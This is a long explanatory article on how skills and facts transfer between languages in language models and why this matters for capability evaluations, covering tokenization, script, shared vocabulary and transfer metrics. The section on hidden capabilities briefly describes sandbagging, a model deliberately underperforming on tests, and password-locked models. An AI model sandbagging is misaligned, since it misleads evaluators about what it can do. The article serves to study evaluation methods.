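# Cross-lingual transfer and the hidden capabilities of language models

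## What are cross-lingual transfer and capability elicitation, and what connects them?

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a language model uses in one language a skill or fact it learned mainly in another. If a model learned long division from English text and can also do it when asked in Hindi, English is the source language and Hindi is the target language. Capability elicitation is prompting or light training that makes a model show a skill it already has. Language technology researchers study transfer largely so that software works for people who don't speak English. Elicitation matters most to people who run capability evaluations, which are meant to test what a model can do rather than what it usually does.

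A fairly common observation connects cross-lingual transfer and capability elicitation. A model fails a task in some language, then does it reasonably well after being given a few dozen worked examples in that language. Either the examples taught the model the skill, or the model already had it and the first test failed to detect it. In the second case, tests of quite different skills may also fail to detect what a model can do.

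### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make its predictions about the text more accurate. This stage takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. The model learns grammar, facts and ways of solving problems because they all help it predict text. A language's pretraining share is the fraction of the text in that language, and for most languages it is far below that of English.

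Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, often for a single task. The data may consist of demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task with correct answers. A prompt is the input that a user gives the finished model, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The same demonstrations can also go into a prompt, where they help only with the answer to that prompt. Experimenters use both methods.

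Before a model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model reads as single units. The tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages. Even with equal amounts of text and equal vocabulary sizes, the number of tokens needed for the same content varied widely between languages. Part of the variation is related to how many spaces a language uses, because most tokenizers do not let a token run across a space. Using bytes, the units in which computers store text, does not remove the inequality either, since Burmese takes about 3.5 times as many bytes as English for the same content. Even a perfectly translated test therefore reaches the model in a rather different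 form from the original.

A language's script, or writing system, adds to the difference. Hindi and Urdu are close relatives, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in Arabic script, so they share few tokens. Bengio and colleagues cite an evaluation across 83 languages that found current models perform substantially worse in languages with non-Latin scripts and in languages with little digital text.

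### The discovery of transfer in multilingual BERT

In 2018 researchers at Google released multilingual BERT, which they had pretrained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. The training used no dictionaries, pairs of translated sentences or markers showing which language the model was reading. In *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, a review of the research that followed, Philippy, Guo and Haddadan (2023) point out that few people expected much transfer from such a model. In 2019 two teams tested for it by fine-tuning the model on task examples in the source language, then applying it unchanged to the target language. This procedure has since become standard. Researchers call it zero-shot transfer, because the model gets no task examples in the target language. In the few-shot variant, it gets a small number.

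In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) at Google had the model label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. After fine-tuning on labelled Urdu alone, it labelled 91% of Hindi words correctly, though it had seen no labelled words in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. When fine-tuned on English and tested on Japanese, it labelled only 49% correctly. They also compared it with the original English-only BERT on finding the names of people and places. When the training and test languages used different scripts, the English model scored close to zero. The multilingual model scored between 40% and 70% even for pairs of languages that shared almost no tokens, so what it had learned from pretraining on many languages went beyond shared words.

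The other team's paper, *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019), covered five tasks and 39 languages with task examples in English only. One task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model scored 82.1% in English and 50.4% in Swahili, its worst language. Guessing would have given about 33%, so some of the skill had transferred to Swahili, but much of it had not. When the model was trained instead on the same examples machine-translated into Swahili, its score there rose to 65.3%. That gain is hard to interpret because a whole training set is a lot of data, which could have taught the model a skill it lacked in Swahili or merely prompted it to use one it already had.

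Multilingual BERT, with 179 million parameters, is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still adapt it to new uses, as in *Multilingual BERT language model for medical tasks* (2025).

### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

The idea that a model can have a skill it does not show needs a definition. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They call it informal because they know of no rigorous account.

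By their definition, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if some "reasonable" prompt leads the model to exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable only if it does not effectively supply the capability. In their example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, since the model could look up every word without knowing any French. A capability is *hidden* from someone, such as a developer or an auditor, if a reasonable prompt would bring it out but that person does not know the prompt, even if a user does.

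A capability can be hidden without any deceit. Evaluators worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test, but that is a special case. As far as anyone knows, a model that reasons well in English and badly in Swahili just fails to apply in Swahili what it applies in English, and is not underperforming on purpose.

Under this definition, it is much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because a single successful prompt is enough to show that it has it, while another prompt might still work after a hundred have failed. Bengio and colleagues raise the same problem for dangerous tasks, where results depend so heavily on the prompt and the test examples that it is hard to prove with confidence that a system cannot do something. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have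 drawn out latent capabilities, skills that a model has but does not show under the prompts used to test it, long after models were released.

Greenblatt and colleagues define possession of a capability by prompts alone, and they say explicitly that this leaves out capabilities that easy fine-tuning would bring out. Much of the cross-lingual evidence comes from fine-tuning, so it needs the broader usage of Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026). In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, they say that fine-tuning *elicits* a capability when it surfaces what was already in the model and *teaches* one when it adds what was missing. They also warn that a latent capability and an absent one can look exactly alike before training starts.

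The dictionary condition applies fairly easily to this broader usage. Suppose a model gets twenty French words with their English translations, as training data or in the prompt, and then correctly translates thousands of other French words. The twenty pairs cannot have supplied those translations, so the model must have learned them elsewhere. Twenty thousand pairs, however, would amount to the dictionary again. There is no obvious place to draw a line between twenty and twenty thousand, and much of the disagreement about whether some training "revealed" a skill or "taught" it is about cases in that range.

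### From a few examples to a doubt about tests

With these terms in hand, the argument that links cross-lingual transfer to capability evaluations takes five steps:

1. A skill that a model learned in language A can appear in language B after a few examples in B.
2. Those examples carry too little information to have taught the skill.
3. So the model already had the skill.
4. A test in B before the examples would have recorded the skill as absent.
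5. So tests of other skills may make the same mistake.

Suppose we give a model 200 pairs of English sentences and ask it to answer yes or no to whether the second sentence follows from the first. It gets 180 right. On the same pairs in Amharic it gets 104 right, about as many as random guessing would, and an evaluator who works only in Amharic concludes that the model cannot do the task. A colleague then fine-tunes the model on 30 Amharic demonstrations and tests it on 200 new pairs, and it gets 164 right.

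The thirty answers in those demonstrations are each a yes or a no, so together they carry at most 30 bits, less than the 32 bits a four-letter word takes up in a plain text file. That seems far too little to encode the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so the model presumably had the ability beforehand and the evaluator's note was wrong. The score rose from 52% to 82%, so the elicitation gap, the difference between the test score and the score that better elicitation would reach, is at least 30 percentage points. The model is still 8 points short of its English score. It may not know enough Amharic words, or better examples might have closed that gap too.

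Each step can fail. Whether the skill appears after a few examples is an empirical question, and the answer may well vary with the language pair, as the zero-shot results for Hindi and Japanese did.

The count of 30 bits may understate what the model learns from the demonstrations. They contain sentences as well as answers, and the model may learn some Amharic from them. Donoway and colleagues also show that a single answer can remove far more than one bit of uncertainty about which rule is right. If a learner has 1,024 equally likely candidate rules and an example fits only one of them, that example removes all ten bits of uncertainty, even though its answer is just yes or no. But the learner must already have the right rule among its candidates, which is close to having the skill and lacking only the cue to use it. Donoway and colleagues suggest reading such cases this way. It is safer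 to claim that a few examples carry too little information to build a skill from nothing. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* offers some support for this, finding that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning.

Part of the jump could also have a trivial cause. If the model had been answering in English while the scoring program accepted only Amharic, it might have learned only which word to write from the demonstrations. The first test would still have underestimated the model. One check would be to give the same 30 demonstrations to a comparable model that scores at chance in English as well as Amharic. If that model also climbed to 164, it would have to be learning more from the demonstrations than the argument allows.

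The model might "already have had the skill" because it learned it from Amharic text in the pretraining data, in which case nothing transferred from English. That would be a serious problem for someone studying transfer, but the evaluator's mistake would be the same, since the skill was latent either way.

The test recorded the skill as absent because it used only one plain prompt. The skill might have appeared if the evaluator had included a few demonstrations in the prompt. So evaluators can avoid this mistake, at least when they have a reason to suspect it.

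The step from language to other skills looks weakest here. In the Amharic case, the English score of 180 out of 200 gives a reason to doubt the Amharic score. Someone who tests whether a model can find flaws in industrial control software usually has no second score of that kind, so a mistake there would be harder to notice, though not necessarily common. Language may also be an unusually favourable case, because a translated question is still the same question. A model that can answer it in English may need little more than a link from the new words to the procedure it already has. For many other skills, the model may have no existing counterpart for a few examples to connect to.

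## How do script, shared vocabulary and share of training data affect transfer between languages?

In the 2019 experiments, multilingual BERT's ability to label words transferred far better from Urdu to Hindi than from English to Japanese. The two pairs differ in too many ways for these results to show why. Hindi and Urdu have different scripts but nearly the same grammar, while English and Japanese differ in script, grammar and word order and share little vocabulary. Languages with the same script are also more likely to be related, to have borrowed words from each other and to have plenty of text online, so a correlation between any one feature and transfer may be due to another. Some researchers get around this problem by artificially changing only one feature of a language, for example by giving English a new alphabet.

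Researchers also measure transfer in two ways, and a result for one may not hold for the other. Zero-shot tests score the model on tasks in the target language, which is close to what an evaluator sees. Other studies measure whether adding source-language text to pretraining lowers the model's loss (its prediction error) on target-language text. A model might predict Arabic slightly worse because it also had to learn English, but still be able to apply in Arabic a skill it learned in English.

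### Script

The largest set of measurements comes from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They ran 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages, and measured transfer by loss. For each pair of languages, they compared a model that read only the target language with one that read equal amounts of source and target text. Say the monolingual model has read *d* tokens, and the bilingual model needs *σ* tokens, counting both languages, to predict the target language equally well. The bilingual transfer score is then

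(2*d* − *σ*) / *d*

Their main results use a *d* of 42 billion. If the bilingual model catches up after 63 billion tokens, the score is (84 − 63) / 42 = 0.5. Only half of those 63 billion tokens were in the target language, so the source text replaced 10.5 billion tokens of target text. A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens scores zero, because it trained on as much target text as the monolingual model and the source text didn't help. One that needs 105 billion scores −0.5.

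Pairs with the same script had a mean score of −0.23, and pairs with different scripts −0.39. Both means are negative, so the average partner language got in the way, and it got in the way less if it used the same script. Taken at face value, the two scores correspond to about 94 and 100 billion tokens, which is not a dramatic difference. (The conversion is rough, because Longpre and colleagues plot normalized scores.)

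This finding is a correlation, and most of the scores behind it are estimates. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 to 90 language pairs directly and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 grid from how fine-tuning on one language changed the loss in others. The estimates agreed well with the measured scores, but the measurements come from only ten languages, and Latin is the only script that several of them share. Some languages also don't fit the pattern. Hebrew was among the five most helpful sources for 11 of 30 languages, although hardly any other language uses its script. Urdu and Pashto had markedly negative scores with every other language, including each other, although both use Arabic script. Across all pairs, the score for transfer in one direction was almost uncorrelated with the score in the other.

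Longpre and colleagues think a shared script helps transfer mainly because it lets two languages use the same tokens. But their tokenizer might have produced part of the effect. Its 64,000 tokens had to cover more than 400 languages, which leaves few for each, and text in a poorly covered language breaks into many small pieces. A billion tokens of training data then contain less text in that language.

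To test this, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, pretrained 39 models with a billion parameters each. Each model was trained on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese alone, or on English and one of the others. They changed only the tokenizer. One tokenizer imitated the ATLAS tokenizer and covered 419 languages, and the others covered 20, five or two. Each had a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens.

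Fairer tokenizers brought the languages closer together inside the models. Von Rad and colleagues measured how often a sentence and its translation were each other's closest match in the model's internal representations. With the 419-language tokenizer, the English–German model matched 90% of sentences to their translations only from the 13th of its 16 layers onwards. With the two-language tokenizer, it did so from the 10th. The models also stored the two languages' facts in more of the same places. The researchers switched off the neurons most important for a fact in one language, then compared the damage to recall in the other language with the damage from switching off that other language's own most important neurons. With the better tokenizer, the first as a share of the second rose from 34% to 56% for English and French, and from 10% to 33% for English and Arabic.

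Yet the choice of tokenizer barely changed transfer. Adding English to the training data made the partner language's loss 0.2% to 0.7% worse on average, depending on the tokenizer, and the differences between tokenizers were small enough to be chance. With all four tokenizers, French benefited most from English, German roughly broke even, and Arabic and Chinese did worse than without it. So poor tokenization doesn't explain the script barrier. Similar internal representations of English and Arabic sentences don't show that learning one language helps with the other, at least as measured by loss.

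It is still unclear whether script itself is the barrier. German and French share English's alphabet but are also related to it, while Arabic and Chinese differ from English in both script and family. Von Rad and colleagues, who had one training run for each configuration, acknowledge this problem and rely on ATLAS, which separates script from family statistically by comparing groups of languages. A more direct test would keep the language the same and change its script.

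### Shared vocabulary

Studies disagree on whether languages that share more tokens show more transfer. Philippy and colleagues list three studies that found this correlation, including Wu and Dredze's, and four that did not support it. Two of those four were controlled experiments.

K, Wang and colleagues (2019) created a language called Fake-English in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* by replacing each character in the English Wikipedia with one that appeared in no other language's text. Fake-English has the grammar, meanings and word frequencies of English but shares no tokens with any other language. They pretrained bilingual versions of BERT on Fake-English and either Spanish, Hindi or Russian, fine-tuned them on natural language inference in Fake-English, and tested them in the other language. Accuracy was lower than for models that used ordinary English, by 1.4 percentage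 points in Spanish, 0.5 in Hindi and 0.7 in Russian.

Fake-English is English in its own script, so changing the script alone had almost no effect on transfer in these models. Transfer still worked better for some languages than others. The model scored 70.9% in Spanish and 65.7% in Russian, though Fake-English shared no tokens with either. K and colleagues attribute such differences to structure, especially word order. When they randomly swapped words in the pretraining text, accuracy in Hindi fell from 59.6% to 43.1%, compared with 33% for guessing. Scrambled text presumably also makes a model worse at each language separately, so weaker transfer probably accounts for only part of that fall.

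The second experiment led to a similar conclusion. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) paired English with French, Russian or Chinese and attached a language label to every word in the vocabulary, so that *Paris* in English and *Paris* in French became different tokens. Accuracy in natural language inference fell by only about a point. They also created extra shared tokens by replacing some words in the training text with dictionary translations. That raised accuracy in Chinese by about three points.

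Sharing parameters mattered far more. When Wu and colleagues gave each language its own copy of the bottom six of the model's eight layers, average accuracy dropped by 23 points. When they also separated the token representations, accuracy in Russian and Chinese was close to chance. They hypothesize that a model forms similarly shaped representations of different languages and merges them to save capacity, which it can do only where the languages share parameters.

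After these results, shared vocabulary looked like a minor factor, and some tokenizer designers set out to reduce it. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) came to a very different conclusion in *False Friends Are Not Foes*. They trained 24 small GPT-style models on English and one other language. A model receives each token only as a number, so they could split all the text with the same tokenizer and change only whether a token had the same number in both languages. In one condition, all tokens that occurred in both languages kept their numbers. In a second, only the half with the most similar meanings across the two languages did, and in a third, only the half with the least similar meanings. In the last, none did. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on an inference task in English and tested it in the other language.

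| Target language | All shared tokens kept | Only those most alike in meaning | Only those least alike in meaning | None kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| German | 69.4% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 35.0% |
| Turkish | 49.5% | 56.1% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Swahili | 48.2% | 49.3% | 43.5% | 33.8% |

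On inference, the models without shared tokens scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, except in Spanish, where they did somewhat better. Their scores for answering questions about a passage fell sharply in the same way. In English, all the models scored between 74% and 80% on inference, so each had the skill in at least one language. Someone who tested the models without shared tokens only in German or Arabic would have concluded that they lacked it. These scores are zero-shot, though, so they don't show how much a few German or Arabic examples would have helped.

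The kind of token also matters. Tokens with similar meanings in both languages made up only 10–20% of the running text, but keeping only these worked about as well as keeping everything. In the Chinese and Arabic text, many were English words.

### Why the vocabulary experiments disagree

Removing all shared tokens lowered scores by about one point in one set of experiments and by about 30 points for Spanish and German in the other. Both used the same task and models of roughly similar size, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Kallini and colleagues point out that earlier studies often confused overlap with other factors, such as how finely the tokenizer splits text. That is a fair criticism of some of those studies, but Wu and colleagues used the same separate tokenizers with and without shared tokens and still found a difference of only about one point.

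A more likely explanation is the kind of model. BERT and the models of Wu and colleagues are encoders, which learn to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Kallini and colleagues used decoders, which predict the next token from the ones before it, as most current language models do. Some independent evidence supports this explanation. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained decoders on English and a clone of English with a separate set of tokens, which is nearly the same set-up as Fake-English. In K and colleagues' encoder, the skill passed from Fake-English to real English almost intact, with scores of 78.0% and 77.5%. Schäfer and colleagues' decoders, trained on equal amounts of the two versions, mostly failed to connect them. The representations of a word and its clone were no more alike than those of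 unrelated words would be, with an average similarity of 0.02, where 1 means pointing in the same direction.

Filling in blanks may itself help to connect two languages, because the marker for a blank is the same token in both, even when they share no words. In most of Wu and colleagues' models, the training procedure also replaced some of the hidden words with random ones, which could come from the other language. One variant drew the random words only from the same language and gave each language its own token representations and output layer. The drop in score then grew from 1.1 points to 4.5. Because the variant made all of these changes at once, the separate effect of mixing in words from the other language is unknown. The encoder and decoder experiments also differ in the amount of training and the text used, so the type of model is only the best available explanation for their different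 results.

If it is right, the results for decoders are the better guide to current systems. But outside the laboratory, almost any two languages share some tokens, such as digits, punctuation and some names. In Spanish and German, half of the shared tokens worked as well as all of them, even when it was the half with the least similar meanings. Having some shared tokens at all seems to matter most. This would fit the results of Pires and colleagues, who found that multilingual BERT's scores on finding names stayed flat over a wide range of overlap. The choice of tokens makes more difference for languages further from English. In Arabic, the two halves differed by 12 points.

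### Writing every language in Latin letters

Transliterating text from real languages into another script also changes which tokens the languages share. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) pretrained decoders on English, Spanish, Russian, Polish, Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and Malayalam. One version of each model was trained on text in the languages' usual scripts, a second on text in Latin letters, and a third on text in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which spells words by their sounds.

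The models trained on Latin letters did best overall at all three sizes tested. The clearest gains were in languages the models had never seen. Using Latin letters raised the largest model's score from 4 to 31 in Bengali and from 12 to 19 in Greek on a test of recognizing what a user wants from a short request, with no training in the new language. The score fell slightly in Arabic, perhaps because the model trained on the usual scripts had already learned Arabic script from Urdu.

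Shared tokens can't fully explain this result, although it looks like strong evidence that different scripts hold transfer back. Transliteration gave Russian and Polish about as many tokens in common as English and Spanish have. It increased the overlap between Hindi and Urdu much less, yet both still improved. Even English improved, from 84.1 to 86.7 on inference in the largest model, although transliteration leaves English text unchanged. One reason may be that Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam need about three times as many tokens in their own scripts as in Latin letters. With one alphabet, the vocabulary can hold longer pieces of words from every language. So some of the benefit may come from better tokenization, which von Rad and colleagues found to improve a model without improving transfer.

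Zhang and colleagues also tried a method from earlier work that requires no new pretraining. They took models pretrained on the usual scripts and transliterated only the data for fine-tuning and testing. The largest model's average score on inference fell from 79.7 to 70.4. The score for Polish fell from 88 to 62, even though Polish already uses Latin letters and loses little more than its accents and special characters. The same procedure helped GPT-2, an older model pretrained on English alone, because it had never properly learned the other scripts. A model's score can depend heavily on whether the text looks like its pretraining data, even when the language and the questions stay the same.

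### Share of the pretraining text

The amount of text in a language affects how well a model learns the language itself. Text in other languages can make up for some of what is missing, and ATLAS includes a formula for how much. It converts everything the model reads into an equivalent amount of target-language text, the effective data:

effective data = *S*(target) + *τ*₁*S*(language 1) + *τ*₂*S*(language 2) + … + *τ*ₒ*S*(all other languages)

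Each *τ* is a weight that expresses how useful a token of that language is for the target language. Longpre and colleagues gave separate weights to the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target in their training mixtures, and one common weight to the rest. The function *S* discounts repetition. As long as the model sees new text, *S* is just the number of tokens. When it has read all *U* tokens available in a language and starts again, each further pass counts for less. After *D* tokens in total, with *λ* setting how fast the value of repetition declines,

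*S* = *U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−*λ*(*D*/*U* − 1))) / *λ*]

Suppose a language has 1 billion tokens of text and a model reads them three times. With an invented *λ* of 0.5, the 3 billion tokens count as 1 + (1 − e⁻¹)/0.5, or about 2.3 billion. The model also reads 40 billion English tokens, all of them new, which add 2 billion at a weight of 0.05. Another 100 billion tokens in other languages, at a weight of 0.005, add 0.5 billion. The effective data total 4.8 billion tokens, more than half of them from other languages.

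More repetition would not help much, because the billion tokens can never count for more than 3 billion in this example, while fresh English text keeps adding to the total. For many languages that limit is close. The collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 0.77 billion of Swahili. However, the part of the loss due to limited data falls only slowly as the token count grows. With the exponent they fitted for Swahili, going from 2.3 to 4.8 billion tokens would reduce that part of the loss by about 17%.

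Other languages also take up room in the model, and researchers call the resulting loss of quality the curse of multilinguality. According to ATLAS, a developer who wants to quadruple the number of languages without making any of them worse needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then gets about a third less text, and transfer from the other languages makes up for the loss. Languages interfered with each other less in larger models, so results from small models may understate transfer in today's largest systems.

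The formula treats a token of English as equally useful whatever the mixture. Schäfer and colleagues' clones suggest that the proportions matter too. Because the clone is identical to English except for its tokens, any failure to transfer must be due to the model or its training. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of ordinary English reached 21.9. One trained on the same amount, split equally between English and the clone, reached 26.1 in both. A model trained on 600 million tokens of just one version reached 25.3, so two separate models would have done better than the shared one.

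With a 90/10 split, the main version reached 22.5, only slightly worse than if it had received all the data. The rare version reached 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a model trained only on the same 120 million tokens. Each token of the rare version was now worth about two tokens in a monolingual model. The representations of a word and its clone also became more alike, with an average similarity of 0.28. The effect was stronger with ten versions. When one of them supplied half the text and the other nine shared the rest, the rare ones did better with 67 million tokens each than with 120 million each in an equal split.

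A plausible reason is that a model trained equally on two versions can learn each one separately. When one version is rare, it's easier for the model to connect its words to what it has already learned from the common one. Most real language models have a similar imbalance because English dominates their training data, and this could help skills spread to other languages.

The evidence for real languages is much weaker. When Schäfer and colleagues trained models on English and French with a 90/10 split, a French token was worth 1.05 monolingual tokens if the languages had no shared vocabulary and 1.27 if they had one. Representations of English and French sentences did not become more alike. The advantage disappeared with longer training. Larger models showed a bigger benefit, but they also did so when the two languages had equal shares of the data, so it may have little to do with imbalance.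 The models were small and the experiments covered only one pair of languages, and Schäfer and colleagues call the result for real languages inconclusive.

### How well these factors predict transfer

Longpre and colleagues tested their formula on language mixtures they had not used to fit it. When the formula included only model size and the amount of target-language text, it explained 64% of the variation in loss. Adding the total amount of text in other languages raised that to 66%. Giving three of those languages their own weights raised it to 82%. So for a given target language, it matters which other languages a model is trained on, and their total volume is a poor predictor of loss.

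Transfer is harder to predict for tasks. In *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026) asked how well one can choose a source language without trying them all. They fine-tuned two older multilingual models, XLM-R and mT5, on ten tasks in many source languages and recorded the zero-shot scores in the target languages. They then used various measures of distance between languages to choose sources, and calculated how far the score from each chosen source fell below the score from the best one.

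When the source language for XLM-R was chosen by similarity of script, the model scored 18% below the best possible result on finding names, 27% below on labelling parts of speech and 43% below on analysing the grammar of sentences. Choosing the closest relative instead gave shortfalls of 18%, 22% and 32%. Choosing by a simple average of six distances, which also covered grammar, geography, the sounds of basic words and the size of each language's Wikipedia, reduced them to 13%, 16% and 27%. The choice hardly mattered for inference, where even script alone gave a shortfall of only 3%. No single distance was best across the tasks. Always using English, the usual default, was the best choice for one topic-recognition test but among the worse choices for several other tasks.

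Similarity in the size of the two Wikipedias was usually one of the weakest guides to choosing a source language. The amount of text may still matter, because this measure favours pairs of similar size, and a small language may get more help from a large one. Choosing was harder for languages with little text. Their average shortfall was 12 to 37 percentage points larger than that of languages with a lot of text, depending on the distance and the model. A statistical model trained on past transfer results removed almost all of that difference, but it requires such results for the same task.

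When evaluators have tested a model only in English, these factors can suggest where its scores are likely to drop, such as in a language that is distantly related to English, uses another script and has little training text. The factors are much less useful for predicting how far a score will drop on a particular task, and the evidence for them comes mostly from models far smaller or older than the ones evaluators now test.

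## Why do reasoning skills transfer between languages better than facts?

If a recent model can solve a school mathematics problem in English, it can nearly always solve it in Thai. Facts transfer less reliably. A model may correctly name the actor who dubs Brad Pitt's films when asked in German, but get the answer wrong when asked in Japanese. The size of this gap depends on how it is measured, and the most common measures are poor.

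### Why target accuracy and the gap mislead

The simplest measure of transfer is accuracy in the target language. Another is the gap, source accuracy minus target accuracy. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) calculated both for 20 models and found that the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about transfer.

One example is Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, on multiple-choice academic questions in 29 languages. The average score outside English rose from 14.2% for the model with 1 billion parameters to 39.4% for the one with 27 billion, which suggests that transfer improved. But the gap between English and the other languages also widened, from 2.7 to 6.4 points, which suggests that transfer got worse.

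Both figures mostly reflect how good the models are in English. The smaller model scored only about 17% in English, so its accuracy could not fall much further in other languages. Across all 20 models, target accuracy rose with source accuracy almost in a straight line (*R*² above 0.94). A new model will therefore usually do better in Swahili simply because it does better in English.

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses a third measure, the transfer score, which is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the target language. This excludes questions the model can't answer in the source language, but models are often inconsistent and may get the same question right on six tries out of ten.

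Suppose transfer is perfect, meaning each question has the same chance of success, *s*, in both languages, and that *s* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The model answers a question correctly in both languages with probability *s*². On average, it answers 1/2 of the questions correctly in the source language and 1/3 correctly in both. The transfer score is the ratio of these, 2/3, even though the model does equally well in both languages. If the model became certain of every answer, the score would rise to 1 with no change in transfer.

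### The HAT score

Bajpai and colleagues propose the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, which compares models as if the questions were equally hard for all of them in the source language. They ask a model each question ten times in each language. The share of correct answers in the source language is the question's pass rate *s*, and the average share in the target languages is *t*.

A model's average target accuracy can then be split into two parts:

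average target accuracy = ∫ E(*t* | *s*) *p*(*s*) d*s*, with *s* running from 0 to 1

E(*t* | *s*) describes transfer: it is the average target pass rate on questions with a source pass rate of *s*. The other part, *p*(*s*), describes how common such questions are, which depends on how good the model is in the source language. Improving either part can raise target accuracy.

To remove the second part, Bajpai and colleagues give every value of *s* the same weight for every model:

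HAT = 2 ∫ E(*t* | *s*) d*s*

With perfect transfer, E(*t* | *s*) equals *s* and the integral is 1/2, so the factor of 2 makes the highest expected score 1.

Ten attempts per question are too few to trace the whole curve, so they fit a straight line through zero, *t* = *ms*. The best-fitting slope is the sum of *st* over all questions divided by the sum of *s*². Putting the line into the formula gives 2 ∫ *ms* d*s* = *m*, so the HAT score is the slope. If the score is 0.8 (reported as 80 out of 100), the model gets a question right about 80% of the time in the target language if it always gets it right in the source language, and about 40% of the time if it gets it right half the time in the source language.

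The benefit is clearest for two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. On a test of factual recall, the larger model had higher target accuracy (25.4% versus 18.0%) and a higher transfer score (61.0 versus 53.5). But their HAT scores were 82.2 and 80.1, a difference well within the margin of error. The larger model knew more facts in their source languages but transferred about the same proportion of them.

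The HAT score ignores questions that the model never gets right in the source language. These have *s* = 0 and drop out of the formula for the slope, however often the model answers them correctly in the target language. On the same factual test, the smallest Gemma 3 model averaged 5.4% in the source languages and 4.6% in the target languages. Its target accuracy was 85% of its source accuracy, yet its HAT score was 48. Many of its correct target-language answers must have been to questions it usually failed in the source language, perhaps through guessing. The score is also imprecise for weak models, and its 95% confidence interval here was 35 to 61.

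### Results for facts, mathematics and concepts

The factual test is ECLeKTic, which Goldman and colleagues at Google built to find out whether a model can use a fact in a language other than the one it learned it in. They sampled Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, and Google's Gemini model wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each. Human annotators discarded questions about general knowledge and added context that foreign readers would need, for example changing "Ambev" to "the Brazilian brewing company, Ambev". After translation and more checks, the test had 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. The model must answer without searching the web.

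Goldman and colleagues assume that a topic with an article only in the German Wikipedia is common in German training text and rare in other languages. If so, a correct answer in Korean shows that the model transferred the fact from German. They acknowledge this assumption but couldn't check it, because the developers of most of the models they tested don't publish their training data.

Bajpai and colleagues used two other tests. MGSMv2 has 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages, in a version that corrects translation errors in the original. MMLU-ProX-Lite is the set of academic questions in 29 languages. Their 20 models are really 17, as they ran two Gemini models with several settings for how much the model thinks, meaning how much intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers. These are the HAT scores of some of them:

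| Model | Facts (ECLeKTic) | Academic concepts (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | Mathematics (MGSMv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 48.2 | 58.4 | 47.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 63.8 | 77.2 | 95.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2 | 90.6 | 97.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.5 | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 60.4 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.7 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 74.2 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
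| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

Facts had the lowest score in 19 of the 20 cases. The exception was the smallest Gemma 3 model, which transferred mathematics just as badly as facts.

Script also mattered only for facts. On ECLeKTic, the average HAT score was 79.1 when the source and target languages shared a script and 61.7 when they didn't. The corresponding averages were 89.6 and 89.1 for mathematics, and 79.0 and 80.9 for academic concepts. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) found that a shared script predicted the transfer of facts better than language or language family did, after accounting for the model's ability and the question's difficulty. For example, Indonesian isn't related to the European languages in ECLeKTic, but it uses Latin letters, and Goldman and colleagues found that facts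 transferred between Indonesian and those languages about as well as among the European languages themselves.

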